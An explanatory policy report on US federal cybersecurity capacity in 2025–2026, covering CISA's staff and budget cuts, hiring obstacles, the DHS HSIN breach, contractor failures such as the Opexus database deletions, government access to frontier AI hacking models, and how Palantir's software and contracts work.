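*Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) cited a source in April 2025 who described a plan to cut about half of the agency's full-time staff and 40% of its contractors. The number of employees did not fall by half. OPM's records don't cover contractors, and there is no comparable public count of how many left.

CISA's budget fell by about 9%, or $268 million, between fiscal 2025 and 2026, a much smaller drop than in its headcount. Matishak and Smalley (2026) overstated the cut in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*, writing that the administration had slashed the budget "by billions". The administration had proposed a cut of nearly $500 million for 2026, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025), but Congress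 gave the agency $227 million more than the administration had requested.

Reports of the 2027 budget request also vary. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) put the proposed cut at up to $707 million. AFCEA explained that the net reduction from the 2025 level is about $386 million after transfers and other adjustments.

The budget request would eliminate 867 funded positions at CISA, but many of those are already vacant. The remaining 2,865 positions would let the agency employ about 580 more people than it did in March. DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that he wanted CISA to have about 2,800 employees, up from roughly 2,200. (Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* reported those numbers but presented the target as a further reduction.) His target is close to the budget's, and either would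 leave CISA about a sixth smaller than it was in 2024.

The request would also end CISA's work on election security and chemical plant safety, shrink its nationwide force of security advisers and sharply reduce training support for infrastructure operators, according to Cybersecurity Dive. MeriTalk reported that it would cut 120 of the 145 positions in the program that manages CISA's partnerships. Most of this work serves states, companies and foreign partners, so the cuts would not directly weaken CISA's orders to federal agencies. CISA could still lose some of the early warnings that these groups pass on.

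### Almost two years of acting directors

CISA's last Senate-confirmed director, Jen Easterly, resigned in January 2025. Trump nominated Sean Plankey, a former Energy Department cyber official, to replace her. A Senate committee approved him by nine votes to six in July 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Pick Advances as Lawmakers Debate Agency's Future* (2025) reported. The full Senate never confirmed him, and he withdrew in 2026. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February.

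Federal law limits how long an acting official can serve, and Andersen's term ran out on 24 September. He stayed on through what Matishak and Smalley called a bureaucratic move. The nomination of Palantir's Michael LoSapio in November restarted the time limit. A former government cybersecurity official told them that the timing of the nomination made the administration's intentions hard to judge.

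At his hearing, LoSapio promised the committee an analysis of the gaps left by the cuts. He did not commit to asking for a larger budget, but said he would return to ask for more money if the analysis supported it (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He also denied that the Capitol was attacked on 6 January 2021. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). A hold is a senator's notice of objection, which can delay a vote. If the Senate adjourns without confirming LoSapio, Trump will have to nominate him again in January, when Democrats take control.

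The delay directly affects staffing. Mullin told Congress that rebuilding CISA would take roughly 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirms a director, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). Even if the Senate confirmed a director in January 2027, the rebuilding would not end until 2028.

### The technology units

The government also lost small teams that helped other agencies build and buy technology. GSA set up 18F, an in-house software consultancy, in 2014. Its engineers built websites and services and taught agencies to split large software purchases into short stages, so that agencies could replace a weak supplier early. GSA closed the unit on 1 March 2025 after classing its work as non-critical.

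The US Digital Service, a White House team, also started in 2014, after the failed launch of the health insurance site HealthCare.gov. It sent experienced engineers to agencies with troubled projects. On his first day back in office, Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and placed the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, inside it. A month later, 21 of the old service's remaining staff resigned together, writing that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems.

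Both teams were tiny compared with a workforce of more than 60,000, but their skills were rare in government. A contracting officer could ask an 18F engineer whether a bid made technical sense, or whether a contract would let the agency take its data elsewhere.

Losses across the government were much larger. *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026) reports that thousands of technologists left. GAO's April 2024 count can't show which skills the government lost when they left. The administration has since started the US Tech Force to recruit technologists for two-year terms.

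### Pay, hiring and clearances

The General Schedule sets pay for most white-collar federal employees. It has 15 grades of ten steps each, with a supplement for expensive cities. The law caps total pay at $197,200 in 2026, so a senior engineer in Washington or San Francisco can reach a point where promotions and annual raises no longer increase pay. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration proposed no raise for DHS's civilian staff in fiscal 2027.

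Job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 commonly offered experienced engineers base salaries of $300,000 or more, plus shares. Agencies can't match that under the General Schedule. This is a particular problem for CAISI, which needs people who understand frontier models well enough to test them.

The government's pay looks competitive for more ordinary security work. GAO's figures imply that federal cyber employees earn an average of $147,000, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the national median for information security analysts at about $125,000 in May 2024. The comparison is rough, because GAO's data is poor and many federal cyber employees are senior or work in expensive cities. But it suggests pay is a much bigger obstacle to hiring an AI specialist than to hiring someone to review logs.

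Agencies can offer more than the standard pay scale in several ways. OPM can approve special salary rates for jobs that are hard to fill, and some agencies pay retention bonuses or repay student loans. DHS has its own Cybersecurity Talent Management System, which lets it pay for specific skills without using the General Schedule's grades. When the system opened in 2021, salaries could go as high as the vice president's, which was then $255,800. DHS told GAO that it could offer pay comparable to that of contractors.

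It is hard to say how well these measures work. Agencies told GAO about 129 programs for recruiting, training and keeping cyber staff, but had evaluated only 13. The Energy Department, one of the few to check, found that a year after it began paying retention bonuses in eight critical roles, departure rates had fallen in four, stayed the same in one and risen slightly in three. In a survey, 61% of recipients said the money had supported their decision to stay. These results don't show how many would have stayed anyway, because there was no similar group without bonuses for comparison.

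Higher pay doesn't shorten the hiring process. If the benefits agency wanted to hire someone to test its claims agent, it would normally have to advertise the job, rate the applicants, give preference to veterans, choose from the resulting list and make a conditional offer. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the rating and the veterans' preference where OPM has found a severe shortage or critical need. OPM extended this authority to AI-related positions in December 2023. GAO's hiring for mission-critical jobs took about 103 days on average in fiscal 2024, according to Government Executive.

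Many security jobs also require a clearance, a formal decision that someone may see classified information. The government first investigates matters such as the person's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and a candidate with another offer may not wait for the result.

CISA's recent experience shows how long hiring can take. Andersen announced plans in March 2026 to hire more than 300 people. In June he expected the agency to have made nearly 200 job offers by the end of the month, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA* (2026). In September about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for clearance, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026). Former employees and outside observers told CyberScoop that the administration's treatment of CISA's staff could also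 discourage people from applying.

Slow procedures are only part of the explanation, because DHS can add people quickly when it has the money and the will. Between September 2025 and March 2026, CISA lost nearly 900 employees while Immigration and Customs Enforcement grew from 22,799 to 30,102. The jobs are different, but both agencies are part of DHS and were under the same secretaries.

### The 2026 breach at Homeland Security

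The Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN) is DHS's main platform for sharing sensitive but unclassified information with other agencies. Its users exchange alerts and documents, coordinate emergency responses, and share information about people of interest and possible threats, according to teiss' *DHS investigating cyberattack on Homeland Security information sharing network*. Intruders broke into the network in the spring of 2026, shortly before the United States hosted World Cup matches.

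Nextgov reported that DHS had twice ruled the intrusion a false positive, an alarm with no real attack behind it. TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* describes an internal account in which the intruders changed files on the servers and used a legitimate web-server program to run malicious code. They also erased logs, set up backdoors and took files containing login credentials. They had roughly three weeks of access before DHS declared a breach on 4 June.

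DHS said that the affected system was an unclassified "legacy" environment, that it had isolated the system immediately, and that nothing indicated an effect on classified networks. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, replied that the information was still "highly sensitive" and that its exposure endangered national security. Paubox's *DHS confirms breach of HSIN information sharing network* reports both statements. DHS's claim that it acted immediately is hard to reconcile with the two dismissed alarms, unless it was counting from the day it recognized the breach.

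The breach shows that security software can raise the right alarm and still fail to protect a system. It produces many alerts, most of them harmless, and an analyst has to decide which to investigate. That is hard when an attacker works through a program that is supposed to be running and deletes the records of what it did. An experienced analyst might have noticed that the web server was behaving oddly, but one who was tired or overloaded might have closed the alert to get to the next.

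Blaming the staff cuts would require more evidence, including how many analysts were on duty, how many alerts each one handled, whether they were employees or contractors, and whether more experienced colleagues had recently left. DHS declined to give further operational details during its investigation. Its headquarters staff, which includes the office of the department's chief information officer, fell by a quarter between September 2024 and March 2026. That is consistent with a shortage of analysts, but the total also covers lawyers, budget staff and many others.

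The same network also had a security failure before the cuts. *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03*, a May 2024 memo by the department's intelligence chief (Wainstein, 2024), describes how a developer's error opened HSIN's intelligence section to people not approved to see it. The exposure lasted from March to May 2023, and those who gained access included private-sector workers and foreign nationals, according to Security Magazine. The failure was a faulty permission setting rather than a missed intrusion, but it shows that HSIN had security problems when DHS had more staff.

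### Did the cuts remove duplication or expertise?

The administration argues that CISA had grown beyond its job. In its first budget proposal, in May 2025, it said some of the agency's offices duplicated effective state and federal programs, and promised to return CISA to defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. Conservatives also objected to CISA's work against election disinformation, which they saw as a way to suppress their views. In January 2026 Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, told a House committee that CISA needed a more skilled workforce rather than a larger one, and that "we have the staff that we need", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

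Critics reply that CISA lost the people it needed most. *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from the office of Sen. Mark Warner, described those who left as "primarily senior career officials". A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates the agency with its former director's claim that the 2020 election was exceptionally secure. If resentment over that claim drove the cuts, officials may not have checked which jobs were redundant.

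The duplication argument is reasonable for some programs. A state can run its own election security program, and ending CISA's version need not affect federal networks. But duplication is a poor explanation for the cuts as a whole, because Axios attributes the losses to buyouts, which employees choose whether to accept, as well as budget cuts. Those who accept are likely to include people close to retirement or with good offers elsewhere, whether or not their work is duplicated.

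The administration's change of direction also counts against Gottumukkala's claim. When he made the claim, CISA had already lost more than a third of its workforce, and within five months Mullin wanted 600 more people. At a House hearing in June, Mark Amodei, the Republican chair of the subcommittee that funds DHS, asked budget director Russell Vought how the government would get a robust and effective CISA workforce, "because I don't think anybody thinks we have it now". Vought said he was willing to work with Mullin on adding staff but had received no formal request, CyberScoop reported.

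None of this shows which skills CISA lost. The House Democrats who wrote to GAO in August 2026 acknowledged that "little is known" about how the cuts had affected the agency's work. They asked GAO to find out how CISA's mix of jobs and contractors had changed over five years, which activities had suffered, and whether the agency was using data to decide whom to hire next.

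## Which security tasks do contractors carry out, and what has gone wrong?

Agencies rely on contractors for much of the daily work of defending their networks, partly because they have too few skilled employees. Some of the resulting failures were the contractor's fault. In one important case, the contractor did its job but the government nearly let the contract lapse. Agencies have also made serious mistakes on systems they run themselves.

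### What agencies hire companies to do

Network monitoring means tracking what is connected to a network and what is happening on it. CISA supplies agencies with tools for this through its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) program. Companies such as Booz Allen Hamilton and CGI have installed the tools, which list an agency's devices, check them for known flaws and send the results to dashboards at the agency and CISA. *What's next for CISA's CDM program* (Starks, 2026) covered the program's plans in September.

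Threat hunters assume that an intruder has already got in undetected, and they search for traces, such as an administrator's account that suddenly logs in at 3 a.m. Once an intruder is found, incident responders work out how they got in, shut off their access and help restore the system. GSA keeps a list of vetted companies that agencies can hire for both jobs. Cloud companies host agencies' data and maintain the servers. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, operates the world's main catalog of software flaws for CISA.

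Agencies contract out this work partly for speed. A company with a contract already in place can send people within days, while a federal hire can take months. Contractors can also provide scarce skills. A specialist firm may investigate dozens of break-ins a year, whereas an analyst at a small agency might see one serious case in a career. Agencies also need extra staff only some of the time. After a breach, the benefits agency from the earlier example might need ten investigators for six weeks and then none for three years, so it would make little sense to employ all ten.

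The drawback is what economists call a principal-agent problem. The agency (the principal) pays the contractor (the agent) to do a job, but the contractor has its own interests and knows more about the work. The agency can't fully judge a company's skill before signing the contract or see how hard the company works afterwards.

Security work is especially hard to judge. If a monitoring company reports no intruders for a year, there may have been none, or the company may have missed them. The form of payment can make this worse, because an hourly rate gives the company little reason to finish quickly and a fixed price gives it a reason to assign cheaper, less experienced analysts. An agency can test the contractor with an unannounced simulated break-in or pay a second company to check its work, but either way the agency needs an employee who can understand the results.

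### The flaw catalog that nearly lost its contract

MITRE's catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. An authorized organization, often the software's maker, assigns the number and publishes a short description. An agency's scanner can then report the same number that appears in the maker's update and in CISA's list of flaws that attackers already exploit. Without these shared numbers, agencies would find it much harder to meet the three-day repair deadlines in CISA's June 2026 directive.

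On 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE board that the contract would expire the next day. In his memo, which Virginia Business quoted, he predicted damage to vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and "all manner of critical infrastructure". That evening CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it to 16 March 2026, according to The Record.

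CISA could have used the option weeks earlier, because it was already in the contract. The agency later blamed contract administration rather than a shortage of money, but that doesn't explain why it waited until the last evening. The principal-agent problem has little to do with this case, since CISA made the mistake and nobody suggested that MITRE was doing poor work.

The service never stopped, so the direct harm was small. But users around the world had learned that the catalog depended on one agency's contract, and CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that rival organizations were already forming. A second catalog would be useful if the first one failed, but it could also give the same flaw a different number, which is the confusion CVE exists to prevent.

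CISA has since replaced the emergency extension with a renegotiated contract. The CVE board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social. People familiar with the new arrangement called it more durable, but the program still depends on CISA for funding.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Pentagon requires the people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft has many engineers abroad, including in China, and about a decade ago it developed a way to use them on Pentagon cloud systems. A foreign engineer would tell a US worker with a security clearance what to do, and this "digital escort" would enter the commands. ProPublica exposed the arrangement in July 2025 and reported that it was critical to Microsoft winning the government's cloud business.

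The escorts' job was to prevent spying and sabotage, but they often lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers asked them to do. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that if a program named "fix_servers.sh" secretly did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". The data at risk included material that directly supports military operations.

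Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it had told the government about the arrangement. But the security plan it gave the Pentagon, a copy of which ProPublica obtained, did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China. This is a principal-agent problem, because Microsoft knew who was writing the commands and an official who relied on the plan had no reason to ask.

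ProPublica documented a serious risk, not a known theft. It reported that the Pentagon sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" in August 2025 about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. Investigators would find it hard to rule out harm, because for nearly ten years the people watching the engineers often couldn't understand what they saw.

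Microsoft said within days of the first story that it had stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud work. In September the Pentagon banned its technology vendors from using China-based personnel on its systems, and told cloud companies to keep a record of maintenance by their foreign engineers (ProPublica described both changes). The record-keeping rule implies that engineers from other foreign countries can still work on the systems. The new rules are therefore weaker than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's first reaction, which was that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems".

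The record could help investigators reconstruct an attack, but it will prevent one only if someone who understands the commands reads them in time. The escort system failed because it lacked such people. The Pentagon's rules also don't protect other departments, and ProPublica found that Microsoft had used its Chinese workforce to support other parts of the government.

### The deleted databases at Opexus

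Opexus, a Washington company, hosts software that more than 45 federal agencies use to handle public records requests, audits and investigations. In 2023 and 2024 it hired twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter as engineers. Both had served prison sentences after pleading guilty in 2015 to wire fraud and conspiring to break into State Department systems.

The brothers passed seven-year background checks, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. A seven-year check in 2023 goes back only to 2016, so it could miss a guilty plea from 2015. But an online search for their names could have found news stories about their crimes.

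When Opexus assigned Sohaib to work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency ran its own check. FDIC officials then warned Opexus's security chief that the brothers were insider threats, according to a Bloomberg News investigation carried by Claims Journal, *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025).

Opexus fired both men in a video call on 18 February 2025. The forum post *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired*, quoting Ars Technica, says the company cut off Sohaib's access but overlooked Muneeb's account. Prosecutors said Muneeb entered the network five minutes after the firing and deleted about 96 databases within an hour. Mandiant, a security company that investigated the breach, counted more than 30 deleted databases and found that he had started during the call.

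CyberScoop's *Twins with hacking history charged in insider data breach* describes other charges in the indictment. Muneeb allegedly copied more than 1,800 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles workplace discrimination complaints, and stole tax agency records on at least 450 people. He also allegedly asked an AI tool how to erase the logs that would reveal the deletions.

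After his dismissal, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees, claiming that Opexus let uncleared staff work on their data and that everyone used the same username and password to reach the databases. He had an obvious motive to damage the company, but his complaint about weak security was plausible. Earlier that month, according to the forum post, he had looked up the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the EEOC, and his brother had used it to get into that person's email. The database stored the password in plain text, which a competently designed system would not do.

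Some of the deleted data was permanently lost. Several agencies told people that public records requests filed over a four-day period had disappeared, and the Export-Import Bank said its outage affected a month of requests. Opexus emailed customers that it had no evidence that the brothers had taken sensitive customer information, but Mandiant found that Muneeb had copied 1,805 files onto a USB drive. According to Claims Journal, experts at one affected agency wrote that the contradiction raised "serious concerns about the integrity of Opexus's claims".

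Opexus acknowledged that it had handled both the hiring and the firing badly. It retrained its human resources staff, helped customers restore data and said the people who had hired the twins no longer worked there. It also extended its standard background check to cover ten years. A ten-year check would have found the twins' 2015 guilty pleas if run in 2023 or 2024, but would miss them if run at the end of 2026.

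A year after the deletions, the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee was still asking Opexus which agencies had lost data and whether it had recovered the databases. Opexus had screened its staff, but not well enough. The committee's letter (2026) noted that the company had a FedRAMP certification, which requires a policy for screening staff.

Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib separately. The court has scheduled a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026.

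### Who received the strongest hacking models, and when

Agencies depend on frontier AI companies for models that can find and exploit software flaws. Defenders can use these models to search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. Given time and money, an agency could hire people to monitor its own networks, but it has no comparable way to produce a frontier model. The company that owns one therefore has unusual power over who can use it.

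Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. The company gave access to about 40 organizations and publicly named 12 of them. The NSA was one of the unnamed organizations, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Commerce Department's AI testing center also had access by late April, but CISA did not, even though it defends civilian agencies' networks.

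| When in 2026 | Who received access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April | NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center received Mythos Preview | Anthropic chose the recipients |
| April | Federal agencies could begin applying for OpenAI's cyber models | OpenAI vetted agencies in the same way as commercial customers |
| June | CISA received full access to Mythos Preview | The White House had not set clear rules for its use |
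| October | OpenAI promised to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, its newer cyber offering | Half the standard commercial price, under an agreement that ends in December 2028 |

The NSA's access was odd because the Pentagon, its parent department, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) noted that most of that dispute was irrelevant to civilian agencies. The Energy and Treasury departments wanted help finding weaknesses in the power grid and the financial system.

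A judge blocked the blacklisting in March, but in September an appeals court upheld a designation made under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Anthropic was only partly responsible for CISA's wait for Mythos. The company had briefed CISA on what the model could do, and Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) could not establish whether turmoil inside CISA had slowed its efforts to get access. The White House was also cautious. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told departments in an email that officials wanted safeguards in place before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", the Miami Herald reported.

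Agencies' technology chiefs grew frustrated because the national cyber director's office had told them so little that they were asking companies what Mythos could do, several sources told Washington Technology (*White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, 2026). CISA finally received full access around the second week of June, but the national cyber director's office still had not set clear parameters for using it, a US official told Defense One (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026).

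Anthropic could decide which agencies to supply, but the administration could stop it from supplying other customers. Days after CISA got Mythos Preview, the administration used export controls to block two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, the public version, was unavailable worldwide until around the start of July.

By July, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which stages simulated attacks on agencies, was running Mythos on the government's own code. *CISA Deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the team had already found a large number of flaws, though the sources did not reveal how serious the flaws were. The flaws still need fixing, and Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, warned in June that AI was not "a magic wand" for that work.

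OpenAI took longer to open its models to the government but then did so more widely. In mid-April it was not yet offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies. A week later it demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cyber specialists, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). By the end of the month it had begun offering federal defenders a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN in a story carried by KION that the company should not be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools".

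OpenAI nevertheless verifies the applicants and sets the price. Under the agreement it announced, government bodies pay half price for Daybreak Blue from October 2026 through December 2028. Agencies that build their code reviews around Daybreak Blue will have to renegotiate when the discount ends, and switching may be expensive by then.

### Failures on systems that agencies run

In 2026, a public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, exposed dozens of unencrypted credentials for important CISA cloud systems, Krebs on Security (2026) reported in May. One file was called "Important AWS Tokens.txt". Criminals watch GitHub for exposed credentials and often try them within minutes.

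CISA later published a report on the leak, which Krebs on Security covered in July. The agency had a playbook for responding to security incidents, but it didn't cover incidents involving GitHub or other cloud services. CISA was responsible for that gap, regardless of who posted the files. It has since replaced the exposed credentials and planned better monitoring. Readable passwords were also part of the problem at Opexus, so this kind of carelessness is not limited to private companies.

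The Homeland Security breach described earlier, in which two alarms were dismissed, also involved an agency's own network. Classified systems may be no safer. Senator Mark Warner said in June 2026 that the general in charge of the NSA and Cyber Command had told him Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner's account, which Paganini took from The Economist, is second-hand and doesn't specify what counted as a break-in. The Associated Press, citing a US official, reported only that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems during a test.

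Responsibility can also be hard to divide between agencies and contractors. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The office ran the systems, and its inspector general had warned that several lacked a valid authorization to operate. But the intruders got in with a login stolen from a contractor. It would be misleading to blame only one side for that breach, and the same is true of many systems that government employees run on software written by companies.

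Contracting makes it harder for an agency to find out what went wrong. CISA could examine its own playbook and replace its credentials. But Opexus's customers at first had to rely on the company's emails, and Mandiant was working for a law firm that had advised Opexus's owner on a merger. A contract can require prompt notice of a breach, copies of the logs and access for the agency's investigators, but the agency has to ask for these terms before it signs.

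## What does Palantir do for federal agencies, and how did it win the work?

Palantir mainly sells software that joins an organization's separate databases and lets people and AI models work with the combined records. For security, the software controls who can see which records, logs what users do and installs updates. Palantir also runs a secure cloud environment where other companies can host their products. It does not provide general cyber defense, and agencies hire other companies to monitor their networks and hunt for intruders.

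Palantir started in 2003 with counterterrorism software for US intelligence agencies. Its revenue reached $4.5 billion in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with regulators. Government customers, including foreign governments, supplied 54% of that.

### Turning records into linked objects

Foundry is Palantir's general data platform. Suppose the benefits agency bought it to connect three databases of claims, earnings and medical letters. One identifies people by Social Security number, another by case number, and the third by name, which may be misspelled. Engineers would first write data pipelines, which are programs that read the records, convert them to a common format and match entries for the same person.

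Palantir's "Ontology" then turns the cleaned-up rows into objects, such as a claimant, a claim or an employer. It links these objects, so a caseworker can go from a claimant's page to the claim and the medical letters without searching three systems. The Ontology also defines actions, such as requesting a missing form, and specifies who may take them. When a caseworker completes an action, Foundry can send the result back to the original database.

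Access rules stay with the data when it is reused. If only medical reviewers may see a diagnosis in the source database, the same limit can apply to every object and chart that uses it. An agency can also restrict access by purpose or for a set period. Someone still has to set the rules correctly, which doesn't always happen, as the Army's 2025 warning about a prototype battlefield network showed.

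Bad matching is another risk. If a pipeline merges two claimants called Maria Lopez, every caseworker who opens either file will see the wrong medical history. Foundry records where each piece of data came from and how it changed, which makes such a mistake easier to trace once someone notices it.

Gotham, the older platform, serves soldiers, intelligence analysts and police. It takes in sensor data in near real time and helps analysts pass what they find to the people planning a mission. It works on the same idea as Foundry, but its objects are more likely to be vehicles, suspects or military units.

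Palantir says it is not in the business of "collecting, mining, or selling data", and that customers connect only data they can already access. This is a fair answer to the common belief that the company owns a giant database about Americans. But combining records can reveal things that no single record does. An official who could already look up individual tax and immigration files learns something new when software matches thousands of them by address. So whether the agency may lawfully combine the files matters as much as who stores them.

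### Letting language models use the data

The Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which Palantir began deploying in 2023, connects language models to the Ontology. Palantir doesn't develop its own large language models, as The Information noted. AIP gives customers access to commercial models and to open models they can run themselves.

A caseworker might ask AIP which claims have waited more than 30 days for a medical report. The model would turn the question into a search, and the platform would run it using the caseworker's access rights. The model might then propose sending reminders to the doctors. If the agency required human approval for that action, the reminders would not go out until the caseworker agreed, and the platform would log each step.

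Setting up AIP this way limits the damage from the hidden instructions, but the model could still misuse a file that the caseworker is allowed to open.

An agency can in principle change the model and keep the platform, as the Pentagon set out to do with Anthropic's Claude after blacklisting the company. Palantir now encourages customers to train open models on their own data. Palantir (2026) told investors on a November earnings call that the defense contractor L3Harris had used this method to outperform its previous frontier model in less than 48 hours and at 95% lower cost. Palantir chose to publicize these preliminary results, so they don't show how often the method works.

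### Updates, hosting and engineers

Palantir built Apollo to install and update its software wherever customers run it. A central hub lists the approved versions and any conditions on their use, such as installing only at night. A smaller program at each site reports what is running there, installs updates and can restore the old version if a new one fails.

A classified network has no direct connection to the internet, so this exchange can't happen automatically. Staff move a package of updates through a controlled gateway or on physical media, and Apollo installs it on the other side. A fix may therefore arrive later than on an ordinary cloud system, but staff at each site don't have to work out the installation themselves.

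Any system that updates many networks is also an attractive target. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software and used it to get into several federal agencies. Someone who took control of Apollo could do the same, so every agency that receives its updates depends on the security of Palantir's own development systems.

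Palantir also hosts other companies' products through its FedStart program. A small software company that can't afford the long preparation for a FedRAMP review or the Pentagon's equivalent can instead adapt its product to run inside Palantir's cloud environment, which has already gone through review. Palantir handles much of the logging, scanning and patching, while the other company remains responsible for its own code. Anthropic joined FedStart in 2025 to offer Claude to agencies. A flaw in the shared environment could affect all the companies in it.

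Palantir also sends its engineers to work alongside customers' staff. At the benefits agency, they might spend the first weeks finding out what each database contains and which fields staff don't trust. They would then build the pipelines, define the objects with the caseworkers and adjust the screens as people used them. Palantir also uses what they learn to improve its products.

These postings help explain how Palantir wins and keeps large customers. The company tells investors that it seeks difficult projects because high installation costs and risks of failure "raise the barriers to entry for competition". It solves a customer's most urgent problem first and uses the trust it earns to expand to other offices. The customer gets a working system quickly, but may come to depend on people it doesn't employ.

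### The lawsuit that opened the Army

In December 2015 the Army invited bids to develop the second version of the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), its main system for processing intelligence. The Army planned to reimburse the winner's costs and pay an incentive fee. Palantir wanted to sell Gotham, a finished product, at a fixed price. It lacked the accounting system that a cost-reimbursement contract required, so it could not make a valid offer.

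Palantir based its challenge on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. The act requires agencies to meet their needs with commercially available technology "to the maximum extent practicable", according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). GAO, which rules on contract protests, rejected Palantir's complaint in May 2016, and Palantir then sued in the Court of Federal Claims.

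In November 2016, Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. USA* that the Army had acted arbitrarily by failing to determine whether a commercial product could meet its needs. The Army's own research had supported buying one. MITRE, which studied the market for the Army, had suggested starting with a commercial data platform and adding to it. A later Army analysis gave its highest score to a mix of commercial software and custom tools, but found that the best commercial products offered similar functions.

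The Army argued that Palantir could have bid but chose not to. Horn called this "somewhat disingenuous" because the Army had asked only for a development project. The Army also said that delay would harm national security, but Horn was not persuaded, partly because the Army expected the contract to run for six years and already had a working system. She permanently barred the Army from awarding a contract under that solicitation.

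The appeals court upheld the decision in September 2018. According to Justia's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), an agency has to determine whether a commercial item meets its requirements, could meet them if modified, or could meet them if the agency changed them to a reasonable extent. The judges stressed that they were not ordering the Army to buy Palantir's product, Federal News Network reported. The ruling was the first by an appeals court on a company's attempt to enforce the preference for commercial products.

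The lawsuit gave Palantir the chance to compete, and after the Army switched to buying commercial software, Palantir beat other companies to win the contract. Later, the Army picked Palantir and BAE Systems from six bidders to compete for up to $823.3 million in further DCGS-A orders, according to Defense Daily's *Army Selects Palantir, BAE Systems For $823.3 Million DCGS-A Support Contract*. This time the contract had a fixed price.

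Its federal business grew steadily after that. Washington Technology's *Palantir invokes its favorite law again* (2026) put Palantir's prime contracts (those held directly with the government) at $262.7 million in the publication's 2021 ranking of contractors and more than $1 billion in its 2026 ranking. The 2016 victory came under President Obama, so Palantir's ties to the Trump administration can't explain it, though they may have helped the company since.

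### Maven, from drone video to a permanent program

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify objects in drone video. Google supplied image-recognition technology for the project, but thousands of its employees protested against helping the military. In June 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract, which ran out in 2019. Palantir was one of the companies that took on Maven work after Google left.

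Besides labeling video, Palantir's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports on one digital map. A model might flag a shape in an image as a missile launcher. An analyst would check that against other reports, and a commander would decide whether to treat it as a target. Maven can then help staff choose an available weapon and pass on the location without copying it by hand between programs. The main attraction is speed, but working faster leaves less time to catch a mistaken label.

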